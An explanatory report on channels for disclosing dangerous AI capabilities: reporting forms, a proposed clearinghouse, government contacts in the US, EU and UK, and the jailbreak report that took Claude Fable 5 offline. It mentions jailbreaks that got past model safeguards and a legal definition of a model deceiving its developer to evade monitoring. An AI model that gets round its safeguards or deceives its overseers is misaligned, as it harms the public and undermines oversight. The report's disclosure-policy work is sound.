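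The normal form is risky for reporting a weapons capability. A conscientious user may paste the dangerous instructions into the field for reproduction steps or attach a transcript, and FLARE-AI could then send them to several organisations at once, some of them by email. If the material is subject to export controls and one recipient is abroad, the user may also have broken the law. The paper describes access controls that would give public databases less detail than developers, but these wouldn't protect a report sent to a developer's insecure inbox. Until this changes, anyone reporting a weapons capability should leave the reproduction and file fields empty and remove public databases from the list of recipients.

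Child-safety organisations recommended that people send the evidence itself to a specialist authority, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and send FLARE-AI only a cleaned-up report that flags the risk and names the model. Some experts wanted to remove the free-text boxes from those reports. This advice suggests a better design for weapons reports too. FLARE-AI could add a fourth opening question, about weapons, and hide the reproduction and upload fields from anyone who answers yes. It would also need an authority willing to receive the evidence.

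Weapons specialists may not have been involved enough to raise the problem. The organisations consulted included Thorn, which works on child safety, but none devoted to biological, chemical or nuclear security. One of the 49 experts came from RAND, which has a biosecurity team, but the paper does not give that person's field.

### A clearinghouse that would judge reports

FLARE-AI moves reports around, and each recipient still decides alone whether they matter. Longpre and Appel proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center in March 2025 to route reports to the affected parties, and Stanford HAI describes the plan as a public clearinghouse of known flaws and developers' efforts to address them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation that would also assess the findings. They designed it for jailbreaks and gave it four functions:

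- **Take in submissions.** It would accept reports all year from users and outside researchers, check who they are and apply NDAs of limited scope.
- **Grade them consistently.** It would use one severity rubric, written with input from all the leading developers, and have outside specialists check whether serious-looking answers are correct.
- **Coordinate the fix and the disclosure.** It would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo with an end date. It could also help developers share defences, for instance by hosting data for training classifiers.
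- **Reward, credit and report.** After the embargo, it would help researchers publish under their own names and pay them from a fund supported by developers. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long fixes took.

The grading would help independent researchers most. The hobbyist with Model Y had to find a chemist, and many people can't. If a researcher admitted to not knowing whether a model's answer was right, a clearinghouse with specialists on call could check it. It could also compare the model with older ones under the same conditions, which few amateurs could do well.

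The coordinator's workload could be a serious problem. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence PBC, told Knight that reporting schemes can get a flood of issues, many of them minor. Security researchers consulted on FLARE-AI expected many reports that differed only by small changes to the prompt. They suggested using software to group reports by meaning, so that specialists wouldn't have to review the same problem repeatedly. Someone would still have to check that the software had not grouped a new danger with an old one. Identity checks would keep out some junk reports, but also some people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

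Developers could also influence the grading, because they would help write the rubric and would pay the rewards. A clearinghouse that upset them could lose its funding. Published figures would offer some protection, because outsiders could see if findings about one company's models kept getting low grades. Fixed contributions from developers, agreed in advance and unrelated to the grades, would offer better protection.

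The plan also needs changes for open-weight models. The embargo would need an end date that does not depend on a fix. The clearinghouse could keep the same four functions, but it would need many more contacts because it would have to notify defenders outside AI, such as chemical suppliers, as well as developers and governments.

### What AI companies already share

The sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum is narrower, covering threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories. In principle, a jailbreak reported to Anthropic could reach Meta through the agreement, even though Meta does not accept jailbreak reports from the public.

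Outside researchers cannot rely on companies to share reports with each other, because the companies decide what to pass on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, though outsiders would see little evidence of confidential sharing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to publish how much they use the arrangement. Neither source names a Chinese signatory, so a researcher would need to report a finding about Kimi or DeepSeek separately to its developer.

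### Leaks, clearances and leverage

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a store of unfixed flaws would be a tempting target for attackers. To reduce this risk, FLARE-AI stores no reports centrally and lets the reporter control who gets them. That protects the website, but every recipient still keeps a copy. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report within a year, the chance that it leaks is 1% with one recipient and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, with ten. A single clearinghouse would make any one report less likely to leak, but one successful break-in could expose all of them.

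It makes sense to share a warning widely but limit the evidence to very few organisations. Ten organisations can safely know that Model Y may have a chemistry capability if only one or two of them hold the model's answers. A clearinghouse that grades findings has to see hazardous material, but it could delete most of it afterwards. Shared training data for classifiers would be harder to protect, because it must contain realistic dangerous requests to be useful. Developers could keep that data themselves and share only the finished classifiers.

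A private coordinator may also lack security clearances. Without them, its staff could not read intelligence on whether a hostile group was trying to use the capability, or check an answer against classified weapons research. They would have more trouble judging how urgent a report is than whether it is correct, since university specialists can mark harmless stand-in questions without secret information. CERT/CC is also less cut off from government than a new non-profit would be, because the Pentagon sponsors its parent, the Software Engineering Institute, and CISA works through its VINCE platform. A clearinghouse could handle most biology and computer-security reports with experts who lack clearances, and refer to government the few that require intelligence. Researchers should never send it possible nuclear-weapon design data.

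A more serious weakness is that no private body can compel a developer to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that FLARE-AI depends on developers' cooperation, but they expect pressure from regulators and fear of liability to encourage it. Experience in software security offers some support for this view. For decades, CERT/CC has persuaded companies to fix flaws, mainly by setting a date after which it will make them public. Longpre and colleagues also cite research showing that outside disclosure greatly speeds up patches.

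That leverage is weaker for open-weight models. When CERT/CC publishes a software flaw, users can install the patch or switch the program off. Publishing the details of a weapons capability in downloadable weights would embarrass the developer but might help attackers more. A coordinator could instead publish that a developer had ignored a serious report, giving the dates but no technical detail. Companies that care about their reputation or want to sell to governments might respond to that. An anonymous group that releases modified weights probably would not, and a coordinator would do better to spend its time on the sharing site and the defenders outside AI.

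## Government contacts that exist today

A government can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which no private coordinator can do. The US government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, about a day after Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Amazon could call senior officials directly, but an independent researcher has to rely on whatever contacts governments offer the public.

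A government contact is useful to someone who has found a dangerous capability if it accepts reports from outsiders, covers capabilities that have not yet caused harm, covers open-weight models, can receive sensitive material, and promises a reply. None of the main contacts in the US, the EU and the UK clearly meets all five conditions.

### How a jailbreak report took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives most of the timeline, largely from unnamed sources on both sides:

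- **Thursday, June 11:** Amazon calls administration officials in the evening and shares a report on the jailbreak. At least five other companies call officials that evening or the next morning.
- **Early Friday, June 12:** Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
- **1 p.m.:** The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details, according to a source at the company.
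- **About 5:30 p.m.:** The White House sends a letter placing both models under export controls.
- **About 10 p.m.:** Users lose access to Fable 5.

The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

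IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, also reports that the episode began with a phone call from Jassy. Amazon would not confirm this, and its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks, according to Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*. Anthropic has since confirmed that Amazon researchers found the bypass.

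The two sides still disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described a narrow technique that had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Katie Moussouris, the security expert Anthropic showed the report to, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

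An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. The official was talking about what the underlying model can do, while Anthropic's defence concerns what the jailbreak got out of it, so both could be right. In Anthropic's comparison, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that the jailbreak report did not demonstrate a dangerous capability. The comparison could not rule out that someone would find a broader jailbreak later.

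Accounts of Anthropic's response also differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be true, since a company may refuse to withdraw a product over evidence it considers weak. Anthropic later trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also blocks more harmless requests.

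Amazon's role is the least clear. IBTimes UK says it was uncertain whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative, and cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked for feedback. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider. Axios, Reuters and Anthropic do not say whether Amazon asked Anthropic to fix the problem before calling officials.

An independent researcher cannot report the way Amazon did, but can avoid one problem that arose in that case. The officials and the company were arguing about severity while the company, by its own account, had no written evidence from the government. Researchers can give both sides something to check by stating which of the four claims their report supports and which other models they tested. The same order would have achieved much less against an open-weight model.

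### United States: the right specialists, but no public form

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the federal body whose work comes closest to assessing a capability report. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

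CAISSI can test a model before any harm occurs, and it tests open-weight models. It has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. A finding about a downloadable Chinese model would therefore fit its work well, as would one about an American model.

NIST describes CAISI as the government's main point of contact for industry, but the only contact listed on its page is for media inquiries. The page has no form for reporting a capability, no secure way to send evidence and no promise of a reply. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with private evaluators as well as developers, so a specialist testing organisation might be able to arrange a way to report findings in advance, but a hobbyist with one finding probably could not.

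NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* has a form for people who want to work with the center, for example as employees, guest researchers or non-profit partners. The form is not a reporting channel. A researcher who has found no better route could use it to ask for the name of a technical contact, but should not include any evidence.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a more established system for outsiders. It takes reports of cyber incidents and software vulnerabilities, the latter mainly through VINCE. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a router, the researcher can report the flaw to CISA so that the manufacturer can fix it. But it is unconfirmed whether CISA would accept a report that a model is generally good at finding flaws, or pass it to CAISI.

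The executive order of June 2, 2026 also provided for an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The clearinghouse, too, is limited to vulnerabilities, so a finding about biology or chemistry would not belong there.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) takes tips from the public about suspected crimes and threats. Its field offices also have weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinators, agents who handle chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and keep in touch with local laboratories and universities. If a researcher sees signs that someone is using a model to plan an attack, the FBI is the right first contact because its agents can investigate that person.

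A report of a dangerous model capability is harder for the FBI to handle when there is no suspect. A coordinator would understand why a chemistry finding matters but might have nobody to investigate and no means of testing the model. It is unconfirmed whether the FBI has a procedure for such reports as of late 2026. A researcher who contacts a coordinator should ask whether the office can refer the report to a technical agency. Possible nuclear-weapon design data needs particular care because ordinary email and public forms are unsuitable for sending Restricted Data, even to a government office.

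The federal government announced further AI bodies in autumn 2026, but whether any of them accepts outside reports is also unconfirmed.

### California: open to everyone, but mostly for harm

California's SB 53 required the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to create a way for AI developers and the public to report a *critical safety incident*. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a secure portal where both groups can submit reports confidentially.

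The difficulty is the definition. The text of the law, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduced in May 2026, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
2. A *catastrophic risk* materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
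4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to produce the behaviour.

A capability that has not hurt anyone cannot meet any of the first three definitions. Deception can count without harm, but it must be directed at the developer, and a model that openly and correctly answers a user's question about a weapon is not deceiving anyone.

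The definition of catastrophic risk is much closer to what a capability report would describe. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For example, the model could provide expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A well-supported capability report could describe that risk, but the risk becomes a reportable incident only when it leads to harm.

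The definition fits cyber capabilities less well. It covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but that part does not cover a model that helps a person write attack code while the person directs the work.

The definition also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This exclusion covers information in a textbook or on a website, but not information available only from other chatbots. By contrast, a cyber jailbreak scores low on Anthropic's severity scale if other AI models offer the same help. To address both standards, a researcher can compare the model with a search engine and with other models, and report the results separately.

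The law does not exclude open-weight models. It counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it, which plainly describes publishing weights. But a model is a *frontier model* only if its training, including any further training by its developer, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

An outsider can estimate this if the developer publishes enough information. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses at each step and by the number of *tokens*, or pieces of text, in its training data. Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters at each step and trained on 30 trillion tokens:

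6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

That is about a tenth of the threshold, so the law would not cover the model even if it were very good at chemistry. The rule gives only a rough figure, and many developers do not publish the numbers needed to apply it.

The hobbyist who tested Model Y, the invented open-weight model described earlier, would struggle to use the portal honestly because they do not know how much computing power went into training the model, have not shown that it gives expert-level help with a weapon, and know of no harm. The lack of harm alone would disqualify the report, even if the other evidence were excellent.

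Counsel Stack also reproduces the rules for the mechanism. A report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with a developer's internal use of the model. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Cal OES or the Attorney General may send reports to the federal government or state agencies after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

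The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, which makes the portal safer for a warning than a public database, but the strictest access limits apply to reports about developers' internal use of their models. Neither the law nor the Cal OES page guarantees a reply to members of the public, and it is unconfirmed whether the portal is suitable for weapons-related evidence. A researcher who tries it should send only a warning, without the evidence, state that no harm has occurred, and ask which agency can assess it.

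Frontier developers must tell Cal OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The definition of such an incident is narrow. If an outsider reports a dangerous capability to the developer and the developer confirms it, but nobody has suffered harm, this duty does not apply and the state may never learn of the finding.

Little public evidence exists so far about how Cal OES handles what it receives. Its first annual report, with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

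### European Union: three forms and an expert panel

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including large chatbots. It has three reporting forms, each with different restrictions.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is the most secure government contact. It accepts supporting documents in any EU language, and people can use its inbox to answer questions and follow the progress of a report without giving their names. But it is only for people with a professional connection to the provider of a model or AI system, which rules out most hobbyists. Legal protection for people who report breaches of the Act was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

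Someone who can use the tool still has to connect the finding to a harmful practice or a breach of the Act. Article 55, for example, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A contractor could report that a provider had seen evidence of a dangerous capability and released the model without assessing it, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

Anyone can use the second form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models. It covers certain AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than the models inside them. The hobbyist with Model Y would therefore have no complaint that the form covers. People who submit a complaint must identify themselves. They get a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the complaint is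 outside its remit.

The third form does cover Articles 53 to 55, but only for companies that have built another provider's general-purpose model into their own AI system. For example, a small firm that runs a tutoring service on an open-weight model could use it to report that the model's developer had ignored a serious risk. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* requires complainants to email a signed form and does not accept anonymous complaints.

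The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The alert must explain the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can respond by demanding information from the provider or evaluating the model itself. If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

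The panel's power to send an alert is far better suited to reporting a dangerous capability than the three forms are. But only the panel can use it, and it is unconfirmed whether the panel has any procedure for receiving evidence from outsiders. A researcher could write to a panel member who works in the relevant field and ask how the panel handles such evidence.

### United Kingdom: expertise without a confirmed reporting route

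The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, including open-weight ones such as Kimi K3, for dangerous capabilities. Its staff could understand a report about a model that had not yet caused harm, and could probably repeat the researcher's test. It is unconfirmed whether the institute has a public route for such reports, can receive evidence securely or commits to replying. A British researcher should start by asking the institute for a named contact.

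The AI Biosecurity Lab has a narrower purpose. According to a government description published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, it will begin with earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent non-profit that works with the UK Health Security Agency and the government's defence laboratory, among others. The description includes research partnerships but no service for receiving reports about AI models.

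The lab's funding could also make some researchers hesitate. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £100 million each, largely in computing power and access to their models. These contributions do not show that the companies would influence how the lab handled a finding about their products. But if the lab started taking reports, it would need to say who decides what to do with them and whether the companies can see them.

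### Where to send a report now

The best contact depends on whether a researcher has found a suspect, a software flaw or only a dangerous capability. Signs that someone is planning an attack should go to the FBI in the United States or the police elsewhere. A software flaw should go to the software's maker or, through VINCE, to CERT/CC and CISA.

For a capability that has not caused harm, American researchers should first try CAISI and British researchers the AI Security Institute, because both have the right expertise. In the EU, someone with a professional connection to the provider can use the whistleblower tool, and anyone else can ask the AI Office to name a suitable contact. University researchers may get a faster answer if their institution introduces them. Researchers should assume that no government is assessing the finding, and keep trying the other defenders, until a specialist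 at one of these bodies confirms that they have read the message.

In the table, "not confirmed" means the contact may or may not offer what the researcher needs, so the researcher should ask before relying on it.

| Contact | Accepts reports from outsiders? | Covers a capability without harm? | Covers open weights? | Can receive sensitive material? | Promises a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
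| CAISSI, formerly CAISI (US) | No reporting route listed | Yes, in its own testing | Yes, in its own testing | Not confirmed | No |
| CISA (US) | Yes, for software flaws and cyber incidents | Software flaws, yes; model capabilities not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| FBI tip line (US) | Yes, for suspected crimes and threats | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
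| FBI weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinators (US) | Not confirmed for AI findings | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Federal AI bodies announced in autumn 2026 (US) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Cal OES portal (California) | Yes | No, except some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Yes, above the computing threshold | Confidential, but suitability for weapons material not confirmed | No |
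| AI Act whistleblower tool (EU) | Only people professionally connected to the provider | Only as part of a harmful practice or suspected breach | Yes, if the AI Act applies to the provider | Secure inbox, but suitability for weapons material not confirmed | Progress updates, but no stated deadline |
| AI Act complaints tool (EU) | Yes | No, for general-purpose models | No, for the models themselves | Not confirmed | Reference number, and notice if outside its remit |
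| Complaints channel for downstream providers (EU) | Only companies building on another provider's model | Only as part of a suspected breach | Yes, if the AI Act applies to the provider | No secure route; uses email | Reference number |
| Scientific panel (EU) | Not confirmed | Yes, when the panel sends an alert | Yes, for general-purpose models | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Not confirmed | Yes, in its own testing | Yes, in its own testing | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
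| AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | No reporting service announced | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

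## Proposals for a dedicated government channel

No government contact now clearly offers independent researchers a public way to report, specialist readers and a promised reply, so several authors have proposed new ones. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* contains the most detailed plan, for an early-warning office in the US government that independent researchers could report to before any harm occurred. But the plan's form, budget and legal protections suit a few large American companies better than outsiders. The agency chosen as host in a companion memo has also lost the reporting system that made it the obvious choice.

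### Why finders stay silent

The plan covers *dual-use* capabilities, which pose serious risks but may also help defenders. The lack of a clear place to report them is only one reason the government may never hear of a finding. Companies worry that an agency would leak their trade secrets, and testers under contract may have signed NDAs. Someone who prompts a model into revealing classified nuclear information could face charges under both the Espionage Act and the Atomic Energy Act. Confirming a finding can also be a crime. If a model produces a supposed design for an illegal drug, for example, the only way to confirm that it works may be to make the drug.

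Kraprayoon and colleagues, who wrote the companion memo, warn that such barriers lead people either to say nothing or to publish too early. They give the example of an independent researcher who posts the details of a hacking capability online.

Most of the proposed remedies would help companies. The office would keep their trade secrets out of public-records requests, avoid collecting details of how they train models, and ensure that a report did not expose them to regulatory action. Whistleblowers would be protected from retaliation by an employer or a contracting party, but this would not help independent researchers.

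### One report, from intake to response

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* illustrates the process with an invented AI tool for biological design. The newest version produces far more workable designs for viruses than earlier ones did, and some of its designs would pass the usual screening of DNA orders. The report then goes through five steps:

1. **Find.** Academic biosecurity researchers test the tool before its release. They bring out the capability by training the tool further and connecting it to other software.
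2. **Report.** The researchers tell the developer. If the law requires developers to report such findings, the company must then tell the government coordinator. If there is no such law and the company keeps quiet, the researchers can go to the coordinator themselves through a whistleblowing channel.
3. **Triage.** The coordinator sends the report to a working group on AI and biology, led by the Defense Department or the Department of Health and Human Services.
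4. **Validate.** The lead agency checks the finding in a Defense Department laboratory. It also brings in other agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to judge what the tool could produce and which defences need strengthening.
5. **Respond.** The agencies monitor this tool and similar ones, and may ask the developer to restrict access to people with an institution behind them and a good reason to use it. They work with DNA-synthesis companies on screening that does not depend on a design's similarity to known pathogens. They can also explore using the tool to develop vaccines.

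The summary of the proposal calls this tool open-source, but the example assumes the developer still controls it. If people had already downloaded it, restricting access would achieve little. Another suggested measure is to attach a signed certificate to each design, showing DNA-synthesis companies what the user asked for. Someone running their own copy could remove the certificate, so this would work only if the companies refused every design without one. Better screening and new vaccines would help whether or not people had their own copies.

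The academics are also less independent than they look, because they could test an unreleased tool only if its developer let them. The hobbyist who tested Model Y, the invented open-weight model, had no such relationship with a developer. Under the proposal, the hobbyist could report the finding through the coordinator's online form. Staff would confirm that it concerned chemistry and pass it to the working group on chemical weapons. The proposal tentatively puts the Department of Homeland Security in charge of that group, with members from the Energy, Commerce, State and Defense departments.

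The group would then have to decide how seriously to take eight correct answers to harmless problems. The proposal recommends adapting CISA's scheme for software flaws, which sorts them by the action needed, such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act". Agencies would first need to agree on what the levels mean, since one official might call a capability "high" if it could cause ten deaths and another only if it could cause a thousand. The hobbyist's report would probably start at "Track" because it doesn't compare Model Y with a search engine. But every working group would include the institute now called CAISI, whose staff could download the model and make that comparison.

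If the finding held up, the agencies could test similar models to learn how common the skill was, and could warn chemical suppliers or allied governments. But the proposal includes no step for replying to the finder and no deadline for triage, so the hobbyist might never learn whether the government was handling the problem or had ignored it.

### A form written for developers

The contents of the proposed report show that the system was meant for developers. They include the developer's name, the model's identity, the sensitivity of the information, a full account of the developer's tests, its current and planned safeguards, and the computing power used in training. A hobbyist could supply only the first three.

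The proposal also recommends that reports leave out fine-tuning techniques, because rivals or thieves might want them. That makes sense for a company's trade secrets. But the academics in the example found the capability partly by fine-tuning the tool, and a government laboratory could not easily repeat their test without knowing how they fine-tuned it.

A shorter form for outsiders would solve both problems. It could ask for the same five things as the cautious first message described earlier. A named specialist could collect the method later through a secure link.

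The proposal also calls for sanctions for inaccurate reports. A company that misstates its own test results may deserve a penalty, but a hobbyist whose chemist misgraded a model's answer does not. The law should punish outsiders only for deliberate falsehoods.

### An office with 15 staff

Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed that Congress put the coordinator in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. They estimated that the coordinator would cost $8 million in its first year. Fifteen staff at $400,000 each would cost $6 million, and the rest would pay for technology, outreach and training. They based these figures on CISA's budget for managing software vulnerabilities.

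The office would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. At the two ends of that range, the cost per report and the number of reports per staff member would be:

- 100 reports: $8,000,000 ÷ 100 = $80,000 each, and 100 ÷ 15 ≈ 7 per person
- 1,000 reports: $8,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $8,000 each, and 1,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 67 per person

Even at 67 reports a year, each person would have nearly four working days per report. That seems enough to read a report, check its category and forward it, though not all 15 people would do this work. The $8 million does not cover testing by the working groups.

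Kraprayoon and colleagues expected most of the early reports to come from five to ten companies. The longer proposal assumes that these companies test their models about four times a year and sorts dangerous capabilities into six areas. If every company reported on every area each time, five companies would send 120 reports a year and ten would send 240. Whistleblowers and the public could also send reports, but neither document estimates how many. The longer proposal says only that independent reporters may send more reports of lower credibility, some of them important.

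The budget therefore does not show what a channel open to everyone would cost. If 10,000 reports arrived, the same office would have $800 for each, and each employee would have to handle almost three every working day.

Excluding outsiders would save money, but the office would miss the findings it was least likely to get elsewhere. Kraprayoon and colleagues would require reports only on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California also uses. Their plan is limited to American companies and American law, so it would not require the Chinese company Moonshot to report anything about its Kimi models. For smaller models and foreign ones, the office would depend on voluntary reports and the government's own tests.

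### After Executive Order 14110

BIS was a natural host in 2024 because it already received capability reports under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to send the government some test results for their most powerful models. It relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that agencies had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warned that this use of the Act might not survive a legal challenge, and Kraprayoon and colleagues added that the next administration might overturn the requirement.

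President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. BIS kept its knowledge of AI chips and export controls but lost the reporting system that the plan would have built on. Congress could still create the office and a new duty to report by statute, as both documents recommended.

Voluntary reports don't need such a law. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest contracts called Information Sharing and Access Agreements, which the Department of Homeland Security already uses. The finder promises accurate and complete information, and the agency promises to keep it secure, use it only as agreed and follow a set procedure if someone files a public-records request. A university laboratory could sign such an agreement before it started testing. Arranging one would be too much work for a hobbyist with one finding,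 but an office could publish standard terms that apply to anyone who submits a report.

Trump's order on advanced AI, signed on June 2, 2026, provides part of what a government channel would need. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), it sets up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before releasing them to anyone else. Agencies will use classified tests to decide which models qualify. According to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the order rules out mandatory licensing or advance approval, and the director of the National Security Agency controls which models are designated.

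The order is about cybersecurity, though, and the tests are for hacking ability. It also put the Treasury in charge of setting up the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, the following month (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) quoted experts who thought that the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

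Staff at IAPS, the research institute that published the longer proposal, welcomed the order as a start on building institutions the government will need as AI advances. That is reasonable, since a report about a model is useful only if someone can test the model. But the order deals with developers, and researchers outside those companies still have nowhere to send their findings. Senator Josh Hawley supported the order but said he would go further by passing a bill he has sponsored with Senator Richard Blumenthal, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

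### Three other designs

In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub that would take reports from companies, researchers, civil society and the public. Besides incidents, the hub would accept reports of hazards, including dangerous capabilities that had not yet hurt anyone. Its form would require as little information as possible. Staff could follow up on credible threats and share them with the Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense departments.

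This proposal is the most open to outsiders, but it would need changes to handle weapons findings safely. To encourage reporting, Croxton and colleagues would give contributors earlier or fuller access to other people's reports. An attacker could file a plausible report to get that access. Contributors could keep their own reports out of the exchange, and shared versions would be redacted, but excluding all weapons reports would be safer.

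The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year. Croxton and colleagues based this range on the budgets of other federal programs. They did not estimate how many reports would arrive, so they have not worked out what an open channel would cost.

**A security-focused incident regime.** In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes making AI companies responsible for reporting incidents. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a *national security case*, a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. One of its claims might be that the model cannot help someone who is not a security expert find and exploit software flaws. Anything that later weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if it hurt nobody, and the company would have 24 hours to tell the government.

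Outsiders could not report to the government directly. Ortega mentions in a footnote that a channel for consumers and companies building on the model may be important, but does not design one. The duty could still help outsiders indirectly. If a company has claimed that its model gives novices no useful help in a laboratory, and a university team sends it results from a harmless trial that suggest otherwise, the company could not keep those results to itself, as it usually can under California's law.

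The company would decide whether the trial weakened its claim, and Ortega does not specify how much evidence this would require. A company could also avoid reports by making very few claims, so Ortega suggests the agency might review each case before release. The proposal leaves open-weight models to future research.

In July 2026, a month after the government forced Fable 5 offline, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed a threat fusion center, a classified channel between the government and the leading AI companies. Hersman argues that the two sides had to improvise in June because they had no agreed facts or procedures. Companies would give the center evidence of suspicious users, dangerous prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, even if no harm had occurred. In return, they would get intelligence about who is trying to misuse AI and how. Hersman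 would start with biological risks.

Hersman describes no way for outsiders to report to the center, and few of them could get the necessary clearance. The center could still help another office that takes reports. If a researcher sent that office a worrying report about a model's biological capabilities, its staff could ask the center whether any hostile group was looking for them. A private coordinator could not do this. Hersman also wants the center to produce versions of its reports at lower classification levels, so the office might be able to tell the researcher something in reply.

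| Proposal | Can outsiders report? | Must harm have occurred? | Open-weight models | Proposed host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* | Yes, voluntarily | No | Not excluded, but its main example assumes that the developer has control | BIS in the companion memo; the longer proposal also considers three others |
| AI Incident Reporting Hub | Yes | No | Not excluded | NIST |
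| Ortega's incident regime | Not directly | No, if the event weakens a safety claim | Left to future research | An unnamed government agency |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | No route described | No | Not discussed | Left open |

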